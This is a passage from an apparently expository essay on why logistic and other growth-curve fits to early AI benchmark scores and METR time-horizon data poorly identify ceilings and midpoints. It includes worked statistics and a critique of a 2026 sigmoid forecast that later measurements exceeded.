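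More seriously for benchmark forecasts, the binomial formula accounts only for the chance error from using a finite set of questions. On a 2,500-question exam, it gives an early score of 1% a standard error of about 0.2 points. Guessing, prompts and tools can easily change a score by more than that. Adding a fixed allowance for such errors makes the weights more equal, and if the allowance is large, the result is close to ordinary least squares on the score. Ordinary least squares is therefore a reasonable default for a large benchmark with mixed test conditions. The choice between raw and logarithmic errors matters even more for METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete.

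A better fitting method won't make an unsuitable curve fit well. *Seer* (2026) used binomial likelihood to fit logistic curves to data from three domains, which showed how performance improves as the number of training examples grows. The fits were poor, and another family of curves had a significantly better average likelihood for every combination of task and domain.

### Krakauer's fits to five benchmarks

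On his five frontier series, Krakauer compared a four-parameter logistic, a four-parameter Gompertz and a straight line, and chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a least-squares fit, leaving out a term that is the same for every curve,

AIC = n ln(SSE/n) + 2p

where n is the number of points, SSE is the sum of squared errors and p is the number of constants. Lower is better. With eight points, going from a line to a four-parameter curve adds 4 to the penalty, so the extra constants are worthwhile only if they cut the squared error by at least 39%.

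By this measure, the logistic was best for MMLU, with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, with a ceiling of 92%. The straight line was best for MATH and for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The Gompertz curve was best for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, but its ceiling was 104%, which no model can reach. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the benchmark had not yet saturated.

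Most of the margins were small. The logistic beat the line by 1.1 on MMLU, and the two S-curves differed by at most 1.3 on any benchmark. On GPQA Diamond they differed by 0.1, so the data gave almost no reason to prefer the logistic, with its 92% ceiling, to a Gompertz curve. The only margin that looked decisive was the 12.9 by which the line lost on that benchmark.

AIC is also too lenient towards complicated curves when there are few points. The standard small-sample correction adds a further penalty:

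corrected AIC = AIC + 2p(p + 1) / (n - p - 1)

On MMLU, with seven points, the correction is 2 × 4 × 5 / 2 = 20 for the logistic and 2 × 2 × 3 / 4 = 3 for the line. This raises the logistic's score from 25.9 to 45.9 and the line's from 27.0 to 30.0, so the line is preferred because its score is much lower.

The usual convention also counts the variance of the errors as a parameter, because the fit has to estimate it. Krakauer's paper doesn't specify whether its AIC values include it. Counting it adds 2 to every AIC, which doesn't change how the models compare, but it makes the correction much larger. The next table applies the correction to the published values with and without counting the variance.

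| Benchmark | Points | Better S-curve / line, published AIC | Corrected, variance not counted | Corrected, variance counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 45.9 / 30.0 | 85.9 / 35.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 / 29.6 | 30.0 / 32.0 | 46.7 / 35.6 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 / 36.0 | 53.5 / 38.0 | 63.5 / 40.8 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 / 43.5 | 52.3 / 45.2 | 59.3 / 47.5 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 / 37.0 | 42.7 / 38.7 | 49.7 / 41.0 |

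The straight line is now best on MMLU and HumanEval, whether or not the variance is counted. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic is still ahead by 2 if the variance isn't counted, but behind by 11 if it is. The usual convention is to count it, which makes the straight line best on all five benchmarks.

The straight lines are still not good long-range forecasts, because they all pass 100%. The correction shows that seven to ten points are too few to estimate four constants and an error variance. It is also only approximate for curved forms, and it assumes independent errors. A running maximum doesn't have independent errors, so even the corrected scores probably overstate how much can be learned from the data. A two-constant logistic with its ceiling fixed at 100% would have as many constants as the line and would never pass 100%, but it wasn't among the three candidates.

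### Why the best fit may not forecast best

Statisticians who forecast the spread of technologies had the same difficulty decades ago. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 curves from the literature and divided them into three classes according to when growth is fastest. They then tested methods of choosing between them on simulated data, where they knew the true process. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible curves than the best one. They conclude that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification", in a passage quoted by Sandberg and colleagues.

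The four curves through 40% and 60% differ much more in their forecasts than in how they fit past scores. When the data are noisy, small chance variations in those scores determine which curve fits best, so a forecaster who picks the best-fitting curve is choosing between very different forecasts by chance.

More flexible curves don't solve this. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam tried 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and measured its errors over the next 10 or 11. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the local logistic, which starts its forecast from the latest observation, significantly outperformed more elaborate forms such as the extended logistic. Telephone ownership differs from benchmark progress and changes more slowly. But these series were at least twice as long as Krakauer's, and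 the extra constants still didn't improve the forecasts. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam concluded that simpler models tend to forecast better and that no single model is best for every process.

Forecasters can instead choose the curve family before fitting. Young (1993), in *Technological Growth-Curves*, grouped many growth series by their characteristics, compared the forecasts of nine curves on them, and used the results to propose a way to select a curve from a series' characteristics. For a benchmark, the forecaster could ask whether guessing sets a floor, whether the answer key allows a score of 100%, and whether the hardest questions are much harder than the rest. The answers would help the forecaster decide whether to include a floor, fix the ceiling or use an asymmetric curve, regardless of the last few record scores.

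Another way to choose a curve is to backtest: hide the latest few scores, fit each candidate to the rest, and keep the one that predicts the hidden scores with the smallest error. *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models* (1992) recommends a version of this for S-curves, and Caballero and colleagues suggest it for deciding how many breaks to include. Backtesting measures extrapolation directly, but only over a short distance. With eight scores, hiding two leaves six for fitting, and two errors are weak evidence for ranking curves.

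A forecaster can also combine several curves instead of choosing one. In Meade and Islam's 1998 study, combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than those from the individual curves. In the worked example, the logistic and Gompertz curves with 100% ceilings forecast 88% and 85% after two years, and averaging them gives 87%. Averaging limits the error from choosing the wrong family, but it can't correct an error that all the curves share, such as one caused by a jump in scores from better scaffolds.

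## Why early scores do not reveal the ceiling or the midpoint

A forecaster who knows that a benchmark's best scores follow a logistic curve still has to estimate the curve's constants. Early scores give a fair estimate of how fast the curve is growing, but very little information about its ceiling or the date of its midpoint.

### Growth and damping

The logistic curve solves the equation

y' = k(1 - y/L)y

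where y' is the rate at which the score y is rising. Without the factor in brackets, the score would grow exponentially. That factor, the damping factor, falls from 1 to 0 as the score approaches the ceiling, and it is the only place where L appears.

At a score of 2%, the damping factor is 0.98 if the ceiling L is 100% and 0.96 if it is 50%. Growth is nearly the same in both cases, so we can estimate k from these scores but learn almost nothing about L. At a score of 40%, the factors are 0.6 and 0.2, so for the same k, scores grow three times as fast with the higher ceiling.

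On a logistic curve with ceiling L, the relative growth rate at score y is k - (k/L)y. Plotted against the score, this is a straight line that falls from k at a score of zero to zero at L. Estimating the ceiling means extending the line until it reaches zero, but early scores cover only its left end. The growth rates estimated from these scores are also noisy, because each depends on the difference between two scores, and both have errors.

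The midpoint has the same problem. While the damping is negligible, the curve is approximately

y = L exp(k(t - t0))

Well before the midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately L·exp(k(t − t0)), where L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t0 is the midpoint. Doubling L and moving t0 later by ln(2)/k leaves this expression unchanged. If k is 1.2 per year, for example, a ceiling of 100% gives practically the same early scores as a ceiling of 50% with a midpoint seven months earlier. A forecaster who can fix the ceiling from knowledge of the benchmark avoids this problem, but one who has to estimate it will usually get both the ceiling and the midpoint wrong.

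### Two curves that agree up to 23%

Curve A has a ceiling of 100%, a slope k of 1.2 and a midpoint at year 0. Curve B has a ceiling of 50%, a slope of 1.463 and a midpoint at year -0.899.

| Year | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| -2.5 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| -2 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| -1.5 | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| -1 | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| -0.5 | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 47.1% |
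| 2 | 91.7% | 49.3% |

From year -3 to year -1, the curves stay within about half a point of each other. Curve B has the higher k, so it grows faster at first, but its lower ceiling slows it sooner. Their relative growth rates are equal at a score of about 15%. Two years after the last shared score, they are 30 points apart.

A score of 20% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of 1.8 points, more than three times the largest gap between the curves in the shared period. Suppose curve A is the true one, and a forecaster has one score from each of the first five dates in the table, all on 500 questions. If the limited number of questions were the only source of error, the odds favouring A over B would typically be about 1.4 to 1. Raising the odds to 20 to 1 would take about 4,800 questions at each date, and the extra questions wouldn't reduce errors from varying test setups.

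The forecaster also has to consider many more than two candidate curves. A profile likelihood shows which ceilings are consistent with the scores. For each ceiling in a range, the forecaster holds it fixed, refits the other constants, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The ceilings for which it falls by less than 1.92 form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

If the five scores lie exactly on curve A, the interval includes a ceiling of 30%, 7 percentage points above the latest score. The interval has no upper end, because an exponential curve with no ceiling fits almost as well. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but that limit can't be inferred from these five scores.

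Biologists get the same one-sided result with tumour growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fits a logistic model to 22 simulated measurements from a tumour's first five days of growth. The measurements showed that the tumour's maximum size was larger than the sizes observed, but they set no upper limit on it.

### What noise hides, and what no early data could show

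A model is identifiable if an unlimited number of observations would, in principle, reveal its constants. The logistic curve passes this test easily. Three exact scores determine its three constants, even if all three come from the far left of the curve. For equally spaced scores y1, y2 and y3, the ceiling is

L = y2(y1 y2 + y2 y3 - 2 y1 y3) / (y2² - y1 y3)

Curve A's scores at years -3, -2 and -1 give a ceiling of exactly 100%. Rounding them to 2.7%, 8.3% and 23.1% before using the formula moves the ceiling to 114%. If instead the middle score is one point too high, the ceiling drops to 43%. If it is one point too low, no logistic curve passes through the three scores, because they grow faster than an exponential. Both errors are smaller than the middle score's standard error on 500 questions, which is 1.2 points.

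The logistic ceiling is therefore identifiable from early scores in theory but not in practice. More data can help in principle, although for some other S-shaped curves no amount of early data would.

Sandberg and colleagues show this by replacing the logistic damping factor with

H(y) = min(1, 2 - 2y/L)

This factor stays at exactly 1 until the score reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. Until the score reaches that point, growth is exponential and L has no effect on it. Suppose two benchmarks follow this rule with k = 1 per year, but one has a ceiling of 50% and the other 100%. Their scores can be identical up to 25%, and a forecaster with infinitely many perfect measurements up to that level couldn't tell them apart. A year after they reach 25%, the scores are 44% and 65%.

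Even scores up to the midpoint may not reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also construct curves that match a logistic exactly up to a midpoint at 50%, then slow down at different rates, reaching ceilings that range from 67% to 100%. A forecaster at the midpoint can infer the ceiling only by assuming that the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

In one of the paper's epidemic simulations, 10% of the population differs from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. Two very different versions of the epidemic produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases depend mostly on the smaller group. Benchmark scores could follow the same pattern if the easiest questions tested recall and the rest required long chains of reasoning. The early scores would come almost entirely from the recall questions, so they would provide little evidence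 of how fast models will solve the others.

Fitting a logistic curve to early scores still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but much of the estimate's apparent precision comes from the assumed formula. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) treats the damping function in a generalised logistic model as unknown. This made its estimates of the other constants more accurate and robust, and represented the remaining uncertainty better.

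### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a set of observations can reveal about a constant. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the information about a constant q is

I(q) = sum of (dy/dq)² / s²

where dy/dq is the change in the curve's height for a small change in q. If the other constants are known, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than 1/I(q). When several constants are unknown, the information becomes a matrix, and the uncertainty grows if changes in one constant can compensate for changes in another.

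*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives the derivatives for a logistic curve with a fixed starting value. With time T measured from the first score, they simplify to

dy/dk = T y(1 - y/L)

dy/dL = (y/L)² (1 - exp(-kT))

The last factor soon approaches 1, so raising the ceiling L by one point raises a score by roughly the square of the fraction of L already reached. That is about 0.01 points at a tenth of the ceiling and 0.25 points at half. Information depends on the square of these effects, so one score at the halfway level gives about 600 times as much information about L as one score at a tenth.

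The next table applies the formulas to curve A, keeping its score at year -3 fixed. The changes are linear approximations.

| Year | Score | Change if k is 10% higher | Change if L is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 8% | 0.9 points | 0.05 points |
| -1 | 23% | 4.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 0 | 50% | 9.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 77% | 8.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 92% | 4.6 points | 8.4 points |
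| 3 | 97% | 1.9 points | 9.5 points |

The curve's sensitivity to the growth rate k peaks around the midpoint and then fades, while its sensitivity to the ceiling L keeps rising. In this example, sensitivity to L becomes the larger of the two more than a year after the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues describe the same shift for a sigmoid growth model, in which early data constrain the growth rate and late data constrain the ceiling.

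The information-geometry paper tested this on simulated coral regrowth, with 30 observations in each fit. When the observations came from an early and a middle date, the confidence region for the growth rate and the ceiling was extremely wide. The paper suggests that the early observations may have contained no information about the ceiling. When the observations came from the middle and a late date, the fit could not determine the growth rate and starting value together.

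Timing matters even when researchers can change the ceiling themselves. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers experiments that do this temporarily to measure the ceiling's effect. Changing the ceiling early was less useful than changing it later, because it has little influence on early growth.

### Fitted midpoints near the present

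Sandberg and colleagues found that sigmoid fits tend to place the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. These two tendencies are equivalent for a logistic curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. Because the errors are not symmetric, a forecaster cannot rely on averaging over many benchmarks to cancel them out.

In a simulated epidemic by Sandberg and colleagues, the estimated midpoint moved later with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived, around day 20. A forecaster who refitted the curve each day would have repeatedly predicted that growth was about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues also cite decades of forecasts that world oil production would soon peak, although not all of these came from sigmoid fits. A July 2020 logistic forecast put the worldwide total of COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million, but the count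 was at least ten times as high by the time they wrote in 2021.

The three-score example suggests one way this could happen. When the middle score was a point too high, the fitted ceiling was 43%, or 1.9 times the latest score, and the fitted midpoint fell about five weeks before the latest score. If the middle score is more than about half a point too low, the fit has no ceiling. Forecasters are likely to discard such a fit as a failure, or the software may return no answer. The fits that remain are then disproportionately those in which noise looked like a slowdown.

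Sandberg and colleagues offer a different rationale for the factor of two. If a forecaster knows only that the ceiling is above the current score y, a natural assumption is that the ceiling has probability y/x of exceeding any higher level x. The median ceiling is then 2y, which is a defensible guess but contains no information about the particular benchmark.

One recommendation is to treat a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping starts early and strongly, in which case the fitted ceiling is more like an upper bound. If a benchmark's best score is 30% and the fit gives a ceiling of 60% with the midpoint at today's date, the fit is therefore not good evidence that scores are halfway to their real ceiling.

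Drawing on experience with at least 15,000 fits, Modis (2007) writes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program similarly tends to underestimate the ceiling, and that noise makes this worse. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

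Early fits can also put the ceiling too high. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, refitted completed outbreaks in Chinese regions using only the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on. Their earliest fits typically put the final number of cases 10 to 50 times too high. They used a curve based on powers of time rather than the standard logistic, so the size of the error may not carry over to benchmarks. Still, Modis's remedy would make any overestimate worse.

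### A simulation with five early scores

Sandberg and colleagues tested whether knowing the growth rate would help by simulating a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a slope of 1 and a midpoint at time 0. They took five measurements, at times -5, -4, -3, -2 and -1, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true values at the first three times are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than that standard deviation, and the true value at the last is 0.27.

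The paper estimates the constants by Bayesian updating, which starts with a prior distribution over possible values and reweights them by how well they fit the data. The prior was uniform from 0 to 4 for the growth rate k, from 0 to 2 for the ceiling L, and from -4 to 4 for the midpoint t0. Over 500 repeats, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when k was known. The paper concludes that knowing k brings the estimate more than twice as close to the true ceiling of 1.

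This result is weaker than it looks because the prior for L had a mean of 1, which was also the true ceiling. A forecaster who ignored all five measurements and reported the prior mean would have been exactly right every time, so an estimate near 1 could come from the data or from the prior alone. Repeating the simulation with a true ceiling of 0.5 or 1.5 would distinguish these explanations.

The averages also hide the errors in individual repeats. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.14 with k unknown and 0.19 with k known. If these describe the spread of estimates across repeats, combining them with the average errors gives RMSEs of 0.18 and 0.19. Knowing k removed most of the average error but did not make a typical single estimate more accurate. Sandberg and colleagues caution that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

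Much more early data doesn't remove the difficulty. Cook simulated the same curve with the same level of noise in a December 2025 blog post, *Trying to fit a logistic curve*. A commenter on the post describes a Bayesian fit to 10,000 points between times -5 and -2, where the curve is below 12% of its ceiling. The fit estimated the slope precisely, with a 90% interval from 0.91 to 1.01, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly identified.

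### How long to wait

Tátrai and Várallyay proposed trusting a fit once the latest value is above a third of the fitted ceiling. But in the completed Chinese outbreaks they studied, the forecast total was still up to twice the true total when the latest count was between a third and a half of the fitted ceiling. They found only moderate errors when the count was above half.

The rule is circular because it uses the fitted ceiling to decide whether to trust that ceiling. A fit that puts the ceiling at twice the current level will pass, however wrong it is. In their own forecasts from March 27, 2020, Brazil's case count had reached 65% of its fitted ceiling, well past the threshold, and the forecast total was 5,288 cases. Brazil later recorded millions. The method assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same.

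Noisy scores that have reached only a third of the true ceiling are too early to reveal the ceiling or midpoint. The LessWrong essay *estimating logistic curves* calculates how many independent measurements it would take to tell a logistic curve from an exponential that never levels off. It starts with even odds and counts the measurements needed to bring the expected probability of the wrong curve below 1/16. In the essay's example, which has a ceiling of 100%, the best-matching exponential stays within 1.8 percentage points of the logistic up to the midpoint.

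The table gives the minimum number of measurements. The columns for noise of 0.5 and 5 points come from the essay. The column for 1.5 points, which is similar to the run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, uses the same formula.

| Highest score, as a share of the ceiling | Noise of 0.5 points | Noise of 1.5 points | Noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 20 | 69 |
| 33% | 3 | 11 | 38 |
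| 50% | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 67% | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 5 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every measurement falls where the two curves differ most and that the analyst is choosing between only two fully specified curves. A frontier series of seven to ten scores with correlated errors would not be enough to tell the curves apart at a third of the ceiling, even with noise of 1.5 points. Estimating the ceiling's level is also harder than detecting that a ceiling exists.

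Waiting for the midpoint is a better rule, but the estimated ceiling can still be far off. Modis's guideline is that data covering half the curve, with about 10% uncertainty on each point, give the ceiling to within 20% with 95% confidence. It comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, his 1994 study with Debecker of some 35,000 fits to simulated data. The abstract gives 90% confidence for essentially the same result. If a benchmark's fitted ceiling is 80%, a 20% error means anything from 64% to 96%, so the forecaster still doesn't know whether models will eventually solve about two-thirds of the questions or nearly all of them.

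Cook generated 16 points at random times from -5 up to a chosen cutoff and fitted all three constants of the logistic curve with a standard software routine. When the cutoff was at the midpoint, the routine failed to find a solution, even with more points. A different routine, or one with limits on the constants, might have returned an answer, but the data would have been no more informative.

Differences in noise probably explain much of the disagreement. If Modis's 10% is relative to each value, a score of 2% has an error of only 0.2 points. Cook's noise was 5 points at every level, which obscures the early part of the curve. The noise in benchmark scores lies between these cases. A score of 2% on 500 questions has a standard error of 0.6 points from the finite number of questions alone.

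The fits improved quickly once Cook's data extended well past the midpoint. With a cutoff at time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With a cutoff at time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. These ranges show the most extreme values from many simulations, so most fits were closer to the true ceiling of 1.

Forecasts of real epidemics show the same problem. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 cases in Chinese provinces and found that predictions were reliable only once growth had reached a mature stage. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* examined French cases from March 4 to March 20, 2020, during the early rise. Leaving out the most recent days changed the forecasts more than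 leaving out the first ones, although R-squared was above 0.99 in every fit. The most recent record in a frontier series has a similar influence on the forecast, and that record may be a lucky one.

A forecaster who waits until scores reach 88% of the ceiling has only the last few points left to predict. Earlier forecasts are still reasonable over short periods, because curves with different ceilings take time to separate. Curves A and B are only 3 points apart half a year after their last shared score, and 11 points apart after a year.

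## A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons, and what followed

A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling for a percentage score can use 100%. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. It has no upper limit because there can always be a longer task, so a ceiling fitted to time horizons depends entirely on the data. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted such a ceiling in February 2026, and METR's next published measurements exceeded it within weeks.

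### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and each task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Each model tried each task about eight times.

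For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-β(ln h - ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. This curve describes a single model and has a ceiling of 100%. The dispute in 2026 was about a different curve, which relates each model's h to its release date.

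GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its chance of success on a given two-hour task was often far from 50%.

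### METR's exponential fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, so in their model the horizon grows exponentially. It doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The R-squared was at least 0.96, though a series of frontier models tends to produce a high value anyway. A straight line in raw time and a hyperbola both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 frontier models, so they decided against curves with more constants, which they expected to overfit. In their appendix on alternative fits, they note that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. They conclude that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict"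 when or whether a plateau will come. METR later added that small differences in such data can produce wildly different ceilings.

This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence for the exponential, because data that don't show where a plateau would be can't rule out an early one.

The units also affect the shape of the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon was about 9 minutes for GPT-4's November 2023 version and 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version, so some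 of the growth between them may have required little extra ability.

### The sigmoid and its error figures

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a three-constant logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (released in November 2025). They minimised the squared error in the raw horizon. The fit put the midpoint at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper and so near the present, as early sigmoid fits tend to do. The paper says METR found a midpoint far in the future, but METR's appendix contains no such estimate.

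A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the ceiling is about twice the horizons measured around that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The ceiling must therefore be a little over 200 minutes, or about 3.4 hours. A logistic with the published midpoint, a ceiling of 205 minutes and a slope of 2.8 per year comes within 11 minutes of METR's horizons for o1, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.

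Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27.37 for their sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they measure error in raw horizons, the quantity the sigmoid fit minimised, whereas METR's fit minimised error in the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows how much the same misses count under each measure.

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
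|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 20 seconds instead of 2 seconds | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5: 151 minutes instead of 137 minutes | 196 | 0.009 |

A 10% miss on GPT-5 adds about 2,000 times as much squared error as a tenfold miss on GPT-2 on the raw scale, but on the logarithmic scale the tenfold miss adds more than 500 times as much as the 10% one. The reconstructed logistic gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a quarter of a millisecond, which is too short by a factor of nearly 8,000 but adds only 0.001 to the total squared error. The sigmoid is in effect a fit to the models of 2024 and 2025, while METR's line also depends on the data from 2019.

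The sigmoid also has one more constant, and both errors are measured on the data used to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call the comparison unfair. A better test would fit both curves under both rules and compare their errors on later models.

### Multiplying two sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also propose an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering:

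h = g1 × b(d) × (1 + g2 × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are logistic curves for base ability and reasoning, and g1 and g2 are constants. The r term is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted midpoints were November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Suppose k logistic curves, each with a slope of 1, have evenly spaced midpoints. Well before the first midpoint, their product grows at a rate of about k. The rate drops by about 1 at each midpoint, and growth stops after the last one. Ge and colleagues prove bounds on the product that follow this pattern. A series of separate advances can therefore sustain growth long after the first has levelled off.

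The model has to plateau because it contains only two components. Adding a third with a later midpoint would postpone the plateau, but data from before that component began to rise would contain almost no information about it. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether another advance as large as reasoning will arrive. Ge and colleagues make this point and leave the question to people who know the field.

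The errors Ge and colleagues report for this model have the same comparison problem. The product of sigmoids had a mean squared error of 203.69, against 27.37 for the single sigmoid, although it can reproduce the single sigmoid exactly if g2 is zero. A version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids had an error of 2,874.67, more than eight times that of the plain exponential, which is one of its special cases. A more flexible curve can't have a higher error than its own special case if both minimise that error. The two flexible models had higher errors because Ge and colleagues fitted them to the probability of success on each task, not to the horizons, so the figures can't show which shape is right.

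Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. In their conclusion they are less cautious, and describe the growth as plateauing or possibly linear instead of exponential. They are right that exponential forecasts are fragile, because 15 horizons can't rule out a later plateau, but their own estimates of the midpoint and ceiling are at least as fragile.

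### The horizons METR published afterwards

The paper's 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published a horizon for it on December 19, 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that horizon as about five hours, which is above the sigmoid's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

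The next table compares both models with the reconstructed sigmoid and with an exponential that starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and doubles every 207 days. The exponential is probably a generous version of METR's trend, because o3 was already above the long-run line.

| Model | Published horizon | Sigmoid | Exponential from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
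| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 4.2 hours |

Both curves were much too low, and in February the exponential was only modestly closer. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above both. The exponential rose too slowly. At one doubling every 207 days, it would have reached 12 hours in mid-December 2026, about ten months late. The sigmoid would never have reached 12 hours, and models had already passed its upper limit.

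An exponential based on recent models did better. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at the recent rate gives a time horizon of 7.2 hours for February 2026, which is inside the interval. Kwa and colleagues had suspected that growth had been faster since 2024, but they had only six models from that period. For February 2026, the choice of years to fit mattered more than the choice between the two curves.

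These horizons are not perfectly comparable, because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor wouldn't make the sigmoid's predictions more accurate, because it would multiply the fitted ceiling by that factor too.

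The product of two sigmoids is harder to judge because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, so the Opus 4.6 result is about equally strong evidence against both. Only models from the second half of 2026 could show which fits better, and by then METR's tasks were too easy. METR (2026) had warned in January that its new suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The latest observation in a chart of record horizons in Poleg's *The Task Horizon* was from April. Although the horizon itself has no upper bound, any set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure, so a series that flattened near 16 hours might only show that METR had run out of hard tasks.

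In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

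Horizons on everyday work may also be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The METR-style figure for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while the internal data imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general capability index, not a measurement, and the internal tasks are of a different kind. The gap therefore doesn't support the sigmoid, which Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's tasks, but it does make it risky to treat a forecast of METR's horizon as a forecast of how much work AI can take over.

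### Expecting a trend to last as long again

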